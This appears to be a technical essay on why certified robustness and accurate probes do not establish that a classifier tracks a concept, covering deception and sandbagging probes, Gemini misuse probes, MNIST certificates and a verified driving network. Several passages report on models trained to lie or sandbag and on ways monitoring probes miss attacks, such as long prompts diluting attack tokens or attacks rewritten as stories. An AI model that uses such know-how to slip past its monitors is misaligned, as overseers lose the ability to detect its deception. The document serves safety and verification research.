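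Sometimes the correlated feature is unrelated to the text's content. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained probes on text embeddings to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The probes caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model.

Google DeepMind ran into a different shift, in prompt length, while building probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on attacks buried in very long prompts full of code:

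| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

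Averaging probably explains most of the failure in the first row. Suppose 200 tokens of attack score +5 each and 900,000 tokens of code average −0.1. The whole prompt then averages about −0.099, so the probe classifies it as harmless even though it scored every attack token correctly. The result in the second row fits this explanation, because that probe is the same kind of linear probe and differs only in how it combines the token scores.

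Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed probe in the fourth row for further work, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The windowed probe avoids long-prompt training, which cost 22 times as much, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### What a verifier would have returned

Most of these probes are linear, so their certificates are exact and cost almost nothing. To see what the certificates would have looked like, take a latent with two activations, where the first measures evidence of a horse and the second evidence of pasture. In the training set every horse stands in a pasture, so horse pictures have the latent (2, 2) and all others (0, 0). Three linear probes fit these data perfectly:

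| Probe reads | Score | Certified radius at (2, 2) | Answer for a horse on a beach, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | z₁ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pasture | z₂ − 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | z₁ + z₂ − 2 | 1.41 | none (score is exactly 0) |

The horse probe and the pasture probe have the same certified radius at both training latents. They also have the same radius in the beach example, where the pasture probe's certificate guarantees a wrong answer throughout a ball of radius 1. The certificates don't show which probe is aligned with the concept.

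The probe that reads both features has the largest radius of the three, so choosing by certified radius would favour it over the aligned one. Ordinary training also tends to favour it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that when a flat boundary can separate the training data, logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent converges towards the boundary with the widest margin. Any feature that reliably accompanies the concept helps to widen that margin.

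For the long Gemini prompts, a certificate would have been correct but misleading about whether the probe could detect the attack. Adding 200 attack tokens to 900,000 tokens of code moves the average latent by only about 0.02% of the distance between a typical attack token and a typical code token. If the certified radius is larger than that shift, the probe provably gives the same answer with and without the attack, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Averaging has nearly removed the concept from the latent that the probe classifies.

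### Tests that do bear on the concept

Testing a probe on a shifted test set again requires an oracle, this time to label inputs where the concept and the features that usually accompany it no longer occur together. One failure on a correctly labelled input refutes the semantic claim, but it does not show where the fault lies. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, reversing the word order or translating them, and trained fresh probes on each altered set. The probes still got worse as the text grew less like ordinary writing. Since each probe had trained on the altered text, the drop in performance probably came from the latents, and a better probe of the same kind would not have reversed it.

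Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because the shift may leave the misleading feature in place. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and the lies shared a template that the paper concedes the probe may have learned. A probe can also pass every test for known confusions and still fail because of another. Von Klinski and colleagues ran one lie detector on Gemma 4 and found it nearly perfect on all three of their tests for correlated features. When they then gave the model a persona, such as a flat-earther, and compared true and false answers under that persona, the detector's AUROC was 0.171.

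The test also needs an oracle that can label the new inputs, which is much harder for lies than for the engineer's frames. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so a label requires knowledge of what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contrary to their false statements. They then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars. Even these labels are somewhat circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because establishing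 that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection.

Localisation checks where in the input the probe's score comes from. For a linear probe on an image encoder, the score is a sum with one term per position, so this is easy to calculate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed the share of the positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline, which was 16% for standard probes and 23% for probes trained on the outlines. The method also showed the reliance on upper corners, which their other visualisations had mostly missed.

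These shares are hard to interpret as measures of alignment, though. By the last stage of the encoder, each position has already taken in information from much of the surrounding image, so a contribution from inside the outline may still depend on the background. A probe may also rely on the wrong feature within the outline. The outline-trained "car" probe, for example, seemed to respond to shiny metal, which is part of the car but doesn't define it. And some concepts, such as whether a statement is true, have no outline.

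Researchers can test a probe by intervening on the latent along the probe's direction and checking whether the rest of the network behaves accordingly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated that a small step in ResNet50's "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. This is some evidence that the direction is related to dogs. But every training method gave similar results, including those that did worst with random backgrounds, so the test did little to distinguish better probes from worse ones.

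Interventions test whether the network uses a direction, which is slightly different from whether a probe reads the concept correctly. Jayabahu compared two probes on a model instructed to deceive rivals. The probe trained on both ally and rival trials read the true bit more accurately. On rival trials where the bit was 1, pushing the latent along that probe's direction changed the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while pushing it along the less accurate probe's direction moved the share between 16% and 93%. The size of an intervention's effect on behaviour is therefore poor evidence of whether a probe reads the concept correctly.

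### Robustness as indirect evidence

Someone who works on verification could reply that robustness and alignment may still be correlated in practice. Features that people care about, such as the shape of a horse, survive small changes to an image, while many accidental patterns do not. A probe with a large certified radius would then be more likely to track the right feature.

Measurements by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues offer some support. They scored ten training methods on how little random noise in the image moved the latent along the probe's direction. The two outline-trained methods ranked highest on both this measure and accuracy with random backgrounds. The two methods that subtract the average latent without the object from the average latent with it ranked lowest on both. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.75, where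 1 would mean identical rankings.

The correlation across the ten methods is suggestive, but they are five methods in two versions each, and training on outlines may improve the robustness and outline scores independently. The robustness score is also an average over random noise, whereas a certificate covers the worst case. With more training images, two of the methods became less robust while their accuracy and outline scores stayed about the same. A correlation across training methods also gives the engineer little guidance about the one probe she has.

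## A digit classifier with certificates that people contradict

If a certified region extends past the concept margin, the classifier is wrong somewhere in that region. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found such errors in a classifier of handwritten digits, taking people's labels as correct.

The classifier sorts images from MNIST, a dataset of white digits on black, each 28 by 28 pixels. It takes the image itself as input, so it is not a probe, but its certificate, like a probe's, guarantees that the answer stays constant over a region. Zhang and colleagues trained it in 2019 and proved that, for 87% of the test images, it returns the dataset's label even if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn a black pixel mid-grey.

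### Making the images and asking people

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to change test digits by at most 0.4 per pixel so that people would read them as different digits. Their automatic method makes many copies of each training image of another digit, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared or resized. These changes rarely alter which digit a person sees. For a test image of a 1, the method finds the copy of a 4 or a 7 closest to it, then moves each pixel of the 1 towards that copy, within the 0.4 limit. Where the 4 has a stroke and the 1 has none, a grey stroke appears. They made 100 images this way without using the classifier, so the same images could test any classifier.

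For a second set, one of the researchers opened 50 random test digits in an image editor that enforced the limit and altered each by hand until it looked like another digit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half unmodified and half altered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of its labellers chose the same new digit. All labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling cannot explain the results. With the limit at 0.4, people saw a new digit in 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

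The certified classifier gave the original label on 96% of the automatic images. It agreed with people on 63% of them according to the paper's detailed results, or 60% according to its introduction. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing randomly among ten digits.

These scores follow almost entirely from the human labels. The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a certified region, so whenever people saw a different digit there, the classifier had to be wrong. If 37% of the labels change, agreement is 63%, and if 88% change, it is 12%. Tramèr and colleagues did not need to find a weakness in the classifier. They accept that the proof is mathematically correct and dispute only that it establishes 87% accuracy under such changes.

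The scores are not error rates for ordinary digits, because the samples are small and the researcher who drew the handmade images was trying to make the classifier fail. But one clear case refutes the semantic claim for a region, and the handmade set contains about 44.

### Why more robustness can mean a worse match

As with the hand-verified probe, a label and a certificate together guarantee correct answers only up to the concept margin. Past the margin, a larger certified radius means the classifier keeps its old answer on more inputs, regardless of the oracle's answer. If people read a digit differently after a change of 0.3, raising the certified radius from 0.3 to 0.4 only adds to the errors.

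*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier of this kind. It sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white, then passes the result to a network. If the original image has only black and white pixels, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 has no effect, because black rises to at most 0.4 and white falls to at least 0.6. The certified radius is therefore at least 0.4, whatever the network. But somebody can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes of brightness 0.4. People then see a 4, although the network's input hasn't changed. A classifier that always answers "1" has an unlimited certified radius.

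Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, because the classifier's output stays the same when the oracle's label changes. They compared several digit classifiers and measured robustness with attacks instead of proofs. The last two columns cover only altered images in which people saw a different digit.

| Classifier | Keeps dataset label under attack, 0.3 | Same, 0.4 | Agrees with people on new digits, 0.3 | Same, 0.4 |
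|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Trained on attacks of up to 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary ABS (thresholds its pixels) | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network, which any attack could fool, agreed with people most often. Within each limit, the classifiers most resistant to attacks agreed with people least. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from a few dozen images at most, but a separate series of networks trained against increasingly large changes showed the same trend. Even a network trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did.

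Test accuracy does not reveal excessive invariance because the dataset contains few of the images that would. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white, so a 4 with faint grey strokes hardly ever occurs. A classifier can therefore rely on features that are accurate on the dataset but too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST and is robust to changes of 0.4, but it does not define an 8.

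A simplified version of the paper's mathematical example has two features. The true label z is 1 or −1. The first feature is z/2, and the oracle labels inputs by its sign. The second feature equals z in 99% of the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right and has a certified radius of 0.5, while one that uses only the second is 99% accurate and has a radius of 1. Shifting the first feature by 0.6 can flip the true label without changing the second classifier's answer. Someone who compared the two by certified radius would choose the wrong one, as with the probe that read both horse and pasture.

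Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks' labels match people's more often, but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 follow-up, no known method reduced excessive invariance while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks.

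### Distances that agree with the oracle

The problem seems to come from how the certificate measures distance. A limit of 0.4 per pixel treats a new pen stroke and a grey haze as equally large changes. The same problem occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A better distance measure would place the pineapple image much farther from the original than the noisy image.

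They define a distance as aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Their lemma states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that equals the oracle. The proof converts each into the other:

- Given an aligned distance, take one labelled example of each digit. To classify a new image, find the closest of the ten examples and copy its label. By the definition, the example with the correct label is always the closest, so this classifier never makes a mistake.
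- Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two inputs to 0 if it assigns them the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

Anyone who had an aligned distance would therefore already have solved the problem the classifier was meant to solve. With any other distance, some input x is at least as far from an input x₁ with the same label as it is from an input x₂ with a different label. Any ball around x that includes x₁ also includes x₂. The classifier may be wrong about x₁ if the certified radius is too small to reach it, and is certainly wrong about x₂ if the radius is large enough to reach x₁.

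The lemma doesn't rule out safe radii, though. Alignment must hold for every pair of inputs, whereas a safe radius only needs a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input with another label. But that bound differs between inputs, and a single radius for a whole dataset has to stay below the smallest margin in it, which can be very small. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) discusses classifiers that judge whether a game level is solvable. Removing one key tile can change the true answer, so a radius of one tile is already too large for such a level, even if other levels could lose many tiles safely.

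### Smaller radii

The obvious response is to certify robustness only to smaller changes. MNIST's limit of 0.4 is unusually large, and the standard limit for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people still give the original label after changes of that size. They trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it within the limit on all 10,000 test images. The attacks succeeded on 2,629 images, which three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled. An altered image counted as valid if two of the four, or one confident person, still gave the original label.

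By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Most of these no longer showed a clear object, but in 39% of them, most raters made the same wrong choice as the classifier. The 7% figure is uncertain because there were only three raters and the pictures were very small. It may also be too low, because the attack was designed to fool the classifier rather than people. So even the standard radius appears to be too large for some images.

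Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a robustly trained network to search for changes to photographs that alter what people see. When the changes had a Euclidean length of 30, or about 20 steps of brightness per colour value on average, about 90% of the time people no longer reported the original category. Random changes of that length have little effect on people, so tests with random noise would have badly overestimated the concept margin.

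A length of 30 is still an upper bound on the margin for most of those photographs, and it is far above the radii anyone can currently certify. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson certified their image networks at a radius of 1. At that radius the certificates probably stay within the margin for most clear photographs, though no experiment has established a lower bound on the margin. A small radius makes a certificate safer because it covers fewer inputs.

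They also leave the rest of the input space unconstrained. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four image classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently put in different categories. Sixty people chose between those two categories. On the pictures aimed at it, each classifier matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, while a person's choice matched that of the majority of other participants 85 to 87% of the time.

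Part of this result follows from the design. When two classifiers disagree and there are only two options, one of them matches any given person, so the average over a pair must be 50%. One of the four could still have been consistently right, but none was. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues' pictures lay outside the small neighbourhoods that robust training covers, so the result does not show a failure of robustness at 4/255.

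### Measured separation between classes

A second reply is to measure the margin from data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed how far apart differently labelled images are in four datasets, using the largest change in any pixel as the distance:

| Dataset | Closest test–training pair | Closest pair within training set | Usual attack limit |
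|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues also proved that if different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both fully accurate and robust out to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input within r of an image from one class is at least 2r − r = r away from every other class, so that image's class is never farther than the others. They conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle, and that the conflict between them comes from existing training methods.

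The theorem is correct, but the measured distances can overstate the concept margin because they only compare images in the dataset, and people can also label images outside it. Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 away from any training image of another digit, yet people saw a new digit in 21% of the automatic images after changes of only 0.3. For those digits, the measured distances overstate the margin by a factor of at least 2.7.

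Yang and colleagues say that some dogs may look like cats, but that such pictures mostly do not occur in clean datasets. This is a good reason to expect high test scores from a robust classifier, but a poor reason to trust a certificate whose region includes the missing pictures. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) likewise notes that measured separation applies only to the neighbourhood of the data. Separation also does not reliably predict robustness. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that trained classifiers differed in robustness across versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes.

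### Learned distances

If no simple distance matches human judgement, researchers can try to learn one that does. DreamSim, for example, compares images through the internal representations of large vision networks, adjusted to fit people's judgements of similarity. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) warn that all such learned distances are vulnerable to attack. An attacker can look for a change that is small by the learned distance but looks large to people.

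They propose a distance that needs no such network. For each image, they take 50 representative training images from every other class and treat the directions towards them as unsafe. To measure a change, they calculate how far it moves the image in each unsafe direction, divide that by half the distance to the training image in that direction, and take the largest result. They use half the distance because the label must change somewhere between the two images, and nobody knows where.

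On ImageNet, they compared 150 harmless corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression, with changes that replace a photograph with one from another class. With either their distance or DreamSim, a threshold could admit most of the corruptions and exclude the replacements. No threshold on the largest change in any pixel could do both. This improves on a fixed limit per pixel, but a replaced photograph is much easier to detect than a few grey strokes added to a 1.

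Their paper also defines an ideal version of the distance that uses the true boundary between classes. Under this version, the oracle is robust out to a distance of 1, so the certificate and the concept no longer conflict. Computing this distance requires knowing the oracle's answer for every input, which is the difficulty the lemma describes. The practical version uses training images in place of the true boundary, so it can be inaccurate where those images leave gaps.

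### From pixels to latents

These results apply to a probe only by inference, because Tramèr and colleagues tested pixels and say their argument implies nothing about a network's internal layers. The basic logic still applies to any certified region that contains latents of both obstacle and clear frames, but people would have to find the error in a different way.

People could overrule the digit classifier because an altered digit is still a picture they can look at. A latent shifted by 2.4 is a list of numbers that may match no camera frame, or may match several with different correct answers. So an engineer could inspect every number in the shifted latent and still miss an error inside the region.

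Ordinary encoders may make such errors more likely. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks without robust training often give nearly the same internal features to inputs with different labels, while such pairs are hard to find in robustly trained networks. With an ordinary encoder, the margin between latents could be close to zero in places, so even a modest certified radius would exceed it.

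Graphs are the closest case that researchers have measured. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as papers joined by citations. People cannot easily see whether changing a few links alters a point's true category. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided human judgement by generating artificial graphs from a known formula, which let them compute the most likely category of any point. In one setting, adding three links changed that category for 47% of the points. A classifier certified against any three changes would therefore be wrong about all of those altered graphs. In another setting, 11 to 30% of a standard graph network's measured robustness consisted of keeping the same prediction after the correct answer had changed, depending on how the researchers chose the links.

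The engineer has no such formula for her latents, and none of the replies gives one. A smaller radius is safe only if it is below a margin she doesn't know. Measuring distances between the latents of obstacle frames and clear frames gives an upper bound on that margin, with the same gaps as for MNIST. The distance between latents is also learned, so the lemma applies to it. If that distance were aligned with "obstacle ahead", she could have classified every other frame from one labelled frame of each kind, and would not have needed ten thousand labels.

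She could train another network to turn latents back into images and have people judge the images. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from a classifier's internal representation. But if a reconstruction shows an empty road, the error may come from the reconstructing network and not the probe.

A more direct test is to follow the approach used with the handmade digits and edit the frames instead of the latents. The engineer can paint the car out of an obstacle frame, ask people to confirm that the road is now clear, and run the edited frame through the encoder. If its latent falls inside the region where the probe provably outputs 1, the certificate guarantees an output that people can see is wrong. If none of her edited frames has a latent in that region, the region may still contain the latent of a clear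 frame she didn't think to make.

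## A driving network checked with a learned road-bend detector

A probe's answer can also be the premise of a rule, such as "whenever the probe's answer is 1, the braking output exceeds a threshold". In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved rules of this kind about a network that Audi developed. The network takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint (the point the car should drive towards) and the car's orientation. It is a backup for a more conventional system that finds objects and lane markings before deciding where to drive.

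Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that when the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left. "Far left" is easy to write as an inequality on the network's few output numbers, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels. Dropping that condition and checking every possible image doesn't work, because the verifier always finds counterexamples, such as images with no texture at all, which experts reject because no camera on the road would record them. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a detector for bends and used its output as the condition in the rule.

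### A proof that starts at a late layer

People first label images by whether the road bends right. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the activations of a layer close to the network's output, until it classifies every training image correctly. This classifier, the road-bend detector, is a probe, and the network up to the layer it reads is the encoder. The remaining layers turn the same activations into a waypoint.

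The verifier searches for a latent at which the detector fires and the remaining layers output "far left". If none exists, no image can cause both, because every image produces some latent at the layer the detector reads. This result, the paper's first lemma, lets the proof skip the encoder, where most of the computation would be. The last layers of the Audi network contained only ReLUs and batch normalisation, a rescaling step that is linear once training is over, so an exact constraint solver could handle them.

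Searching over all possible latents is usually too strict, since most of them don't come from any image. A second lemma lets the verifier search only a set that contains the latent of every possible image, and bound propagation can compute such a set. When that set is still too large for a proof, Cheng and colleagues use a smaller region built from the training images. For example, if an activation ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on those images, the region includes only latents where that activation lies between those values.

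A new image may produce a latent outside this region, so a runtime monitor compares each activation with its recorded range while the car drives and raises a warning when one falls outside. The proof applies only to images that pass the monitor.

Ranges for single activations often left the region too large, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring activations. A made-up network with two activations, z₁ and z₂, shows why this helps. Suppose both activations ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and z₂ − z₁ stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The detector fires when z₁ > 0.6. The steering output is 2z₂ − 1, where −1 is full left, 0 is straight and 1 is full right, and "far left" means −0.5 or lower.

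With the ranges alone, the verifier finds the counterexample (0.9, 0.1), where the detector fires and the steering is −0.8. Adding the limit on the difference excludes that latent. Whenever the detector fires, z₂ is then above 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the steering is above −0.2 and never far left. But the verifier cannot rule out steering straight, because the latent (0.65, 0.5) is inside the region, the detector fires there, and the steering is 0.

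The results for the Audi network were similar. Cheng and colleagues proved, subject to the monitor, that the network never suggests steering far left when the detector reports a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight, which they suspect is mainly due to a limitation of the network itself.

The detector could also be responsible. If it fires on a straight road and the network correctly steers straight, that latent is a counterexample to the rule. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", which can fail because a concept detector is wrong or because the network's output is wrong. The rule may also be too strict for slight bends. The steering output changes continuously with the latent, so the rule holds only if the detector does not fire on a road that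 is beginning to curve until the steering has clearly left the straight position. Or the region may contain latents that no image produces. The driving-network paper gives neither counterexamples nor error rates for the detector, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### The assumption about roads

Up to this point the proof relates the detector's answer to the steering, and roads do not come into it. Cheng and colleagues connect it to roads with an assumption they call "Perfect Generalization". It says that a detector that is right about every training image "also perfectly characterizes" the property on all other inputs. Here it is next to the semantic claim:

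- Perfect generalisation: for every input x, detector(encoder(x)) = 1 if and only if the road in x bends right.
- Semantic claim: for all x in X, probe(encoder(x)) = oracle(x).

These are the same statement, with X extended to every possible array of pixels, including pure noise. The method therefore assumes the full semantic claim and proves a separate fact about how the detector and the steering are related. Cheng and colleagues label the claim an assumption and discuss what happens when it fails.

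Classifying every training image correctly is weak evidence that the detector recognises bends, as the object probes that relied on backgrounds showed. The Audi data came from one segment of the German A9 highway, recorded in different weather and from different lanes. If that segment has only a few right bends, a detector could classify them all correctly by recognising a bridge or noise barrier beside them.

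The safety conclusion depends on only half of the assumption, that the detector fires on every bend. If it also fires on some straight roads, the proof covers those images too, and the conclusion about bends still holds. False alarms only make the proof harder to find, as with steering straight.

This check doesn't need the concept margin, which limited the certificates in the earlier cases. The rule relies on the detector to tell bends from straight roads instead of requiring one answer throughout the region, so the region may contain the latents of both. The proof doesn't cover any bend that the detector misses.

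### What the 1 − γ guarantee covers

When the detector makes mistakes, each image falls into one of four groups. Cheng and colleagues give each group a probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | α | β |
| Detector does not fire | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers all images in the top row, and those in the bottom right can't break the rule because it applies only to bends. Assuming the latents are inside the region, only images in the bottom left, the γ group, can break the rule, so it holds with probability at least 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues also require the network to steer safely on any training bends that the detector misses. The inequality holds without this requirement, but it stops engineers from accepting a network that has already failed on a known bend.

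The figure 1 − γ can make the detector look much better than it is. If 1,000 of 10,000 images show a bend and the detector catches 900 of them, γ is 100/10,000, or 1%, and the guarantee is 99%. But the proof leaves out the tenth of the bends that the detector misses. Most of the 99% comes from the 9,000 images without a bend, where the rule could not have failed. Recall, the share of bends that the detector catches, is more informative. It is α/(α + γ), or 90% here.

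A detector that never fires shows the problem most clearly. A statement of the form "if the detector fires, the network never steers far left" is true whenever the detector doesn't fire, just as "every unicorn in this stable is white" is true of a stable without unicorns. The solver looks for a latent where the detector fires, finds none, and reports that the rule holds. It would equally prove that the network never steers right, or never steers straight, when the detector fires. If the property is rare, the guarantee is high as well:

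| Detector | Images with the property | Missed (γ) | Guarantee (1 − γ) | Property images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nine bends in ten | 10% | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| Never fires | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Never fires, rare property | 1% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Perfect accuracy on a training set that contains bends rules out a detector that never fires. The detector can still miss some bends, and an engineer may be tempted to make it miss more so that a proof succeeds. In the example with two activations, the verifier could not prove that the network never steers straight on a bend. Suppose the engineer raises the detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. Now z₂ is above 0.6 whenever the detector fires, so the steering is above 0.2 and the proof succeeds. The network has not changed. The detector has stopped firing for latents with z₁ between 0.6 and 0.8, and any bends among them have moved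 from α to γ. Anyone who adjusts a detector until the proof succeeds should measure its recall again.

With one extra query, the solver can check whether the detector fires anywhere in the region. This check only exposes a detector that never fires there. A detector that never fires on any real image could still pass, because the latent the solver finds may not correspond to an image. Counting how many labelled bends the detector catches is a better test, but it requires the oracle again.

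The guarantee also applies to single images, not to whole journeys. At ten images a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images, and a γ of 1% allows the detector to miss a bend in 360 of them. Consecutive images look alike, so the misses would probably come in runs. The detector might miss a foggy bend in thirty consecutive images, leaving the car without a guarantee for three seconds in the middle of the bend.

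### Properties the late layer does not show

For some properties, Cheng and colleagues could not train a useful detector at all. One was whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes. The trained classifier behaved almost like "fair coin flipping", so they could not prove that the network is safe when such traffic is present. They suggest that a network with a waypoint as its only output discards whatever it does not need for the waypoint before it reaches its last layers. (The loss of information in an encoder matters even more for a robot's hazard classifier.)

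The 1 − γ formula can produce a high guarantee even when the detector is only guessing. If 10% of images show a car in the next lane and the detector classifies half of them correctly by chance, γ is 5% and the guarantee is 95%.

Attaching the detector to an earlier layer might help, because earlier layers have discarded less information. But the verifier would then have to analyse more layers between the detector and the output, which makes a proof harder. The lemma was useful because it kept the number of those layers small.

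### How large the misses can be

Cheng and colleagues give no value of γ for the Audi detector, but research on a similar type of detector indicates how high the miss rate can be. Feature-Guided Analysis builds a decision tree on a network's activations and extracts rules such as "if this neuron is at most 0.68 and that one at most 0.34, the feature is present". In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two new networks and compared their results with those of the original study. The last two rows below come from the original study. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, α/(α + β).

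| Network | Average precision on test images | Average recall on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Lymphoma types in tissue images | 99.4% | 46.1% |
| TaxiNet (keeps an aircraft on the centre line) | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (finds objects on the road) | 74.3% | 32.1% |

The rule for "pedestrian present" had a recall of 35%. A proof that the car always brakes when this rule fires would not cover the other 65% of images with pedestrians. The TaxiNet rule for "no skid marks" caught 60% of such images in the training set and none in the test set.

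These rules miss so much partly because the method keeps only rules with no false alarms on the training images, which favours narrow ones. That makes sense for explaining a network, but a safety rule of the form "if the detector fires" needs broad ones, because misses, unlike false alarms, weaken its conclusion. A follow-up paper, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, 2026), combined several rules into one detector. Recall on test images rose by about 26% for the digits and 31% for the tissue images, while precision fell by less than 1%.

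### Keeping the region and the miss rate up to date

Both the region and γ come from data collected before the car is on the road, and driving conditions can change either one. Most of the same researchers' later work is about the region.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that ordinary monitors warned too often on a laboratory race track, because slight changes in daylight pushed activations outside their recorded ranges. The best of these monitors gave a false warning on 0.62% of images, or about one every 16 seconds at ten images a second. Cheng therefore widened the region of activations that the monitor accepts. For each training image, bound propagation computes the range of activations that any small change to the image could cause, and the region includes that whole range. The monitor then provably never warns about an image that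 close to a training image. False warnings fell to 0.125% of images, or one every 80 seconds, and the monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often. Some other monitors gave no false warnings but hardly ever gave any warning.

A wider region also gives the safety proof more to cover. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, looked for ways to avoid redoing the whole proof each time the region grew. They drove a one-tenth-scale car round a track, recorded every activation that left the region, and widened the region to include it. The old proof had shown that every latent in some set S after the second layer leads to a safe output, so they only had to show that the widened region still lands inside S after two layers. In one of their small examples, interval bounds put a neuron's maximum at 12.4, above the old proof's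 limit of 12, but an exact calculation showed that it never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applied. In four tests on the car's network, the new proof took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time.

Neither technique checks a concept detector. The monitor tests whether a latent resembles those seen in training, and the detector can be wrong about a frame that passes. When a frame fails and the engineer extends the proof to include it, the proof now uses the detector on a kind of frame nobody has tested it on. She needs to have the new frames labelled and count the detector's misses among them.

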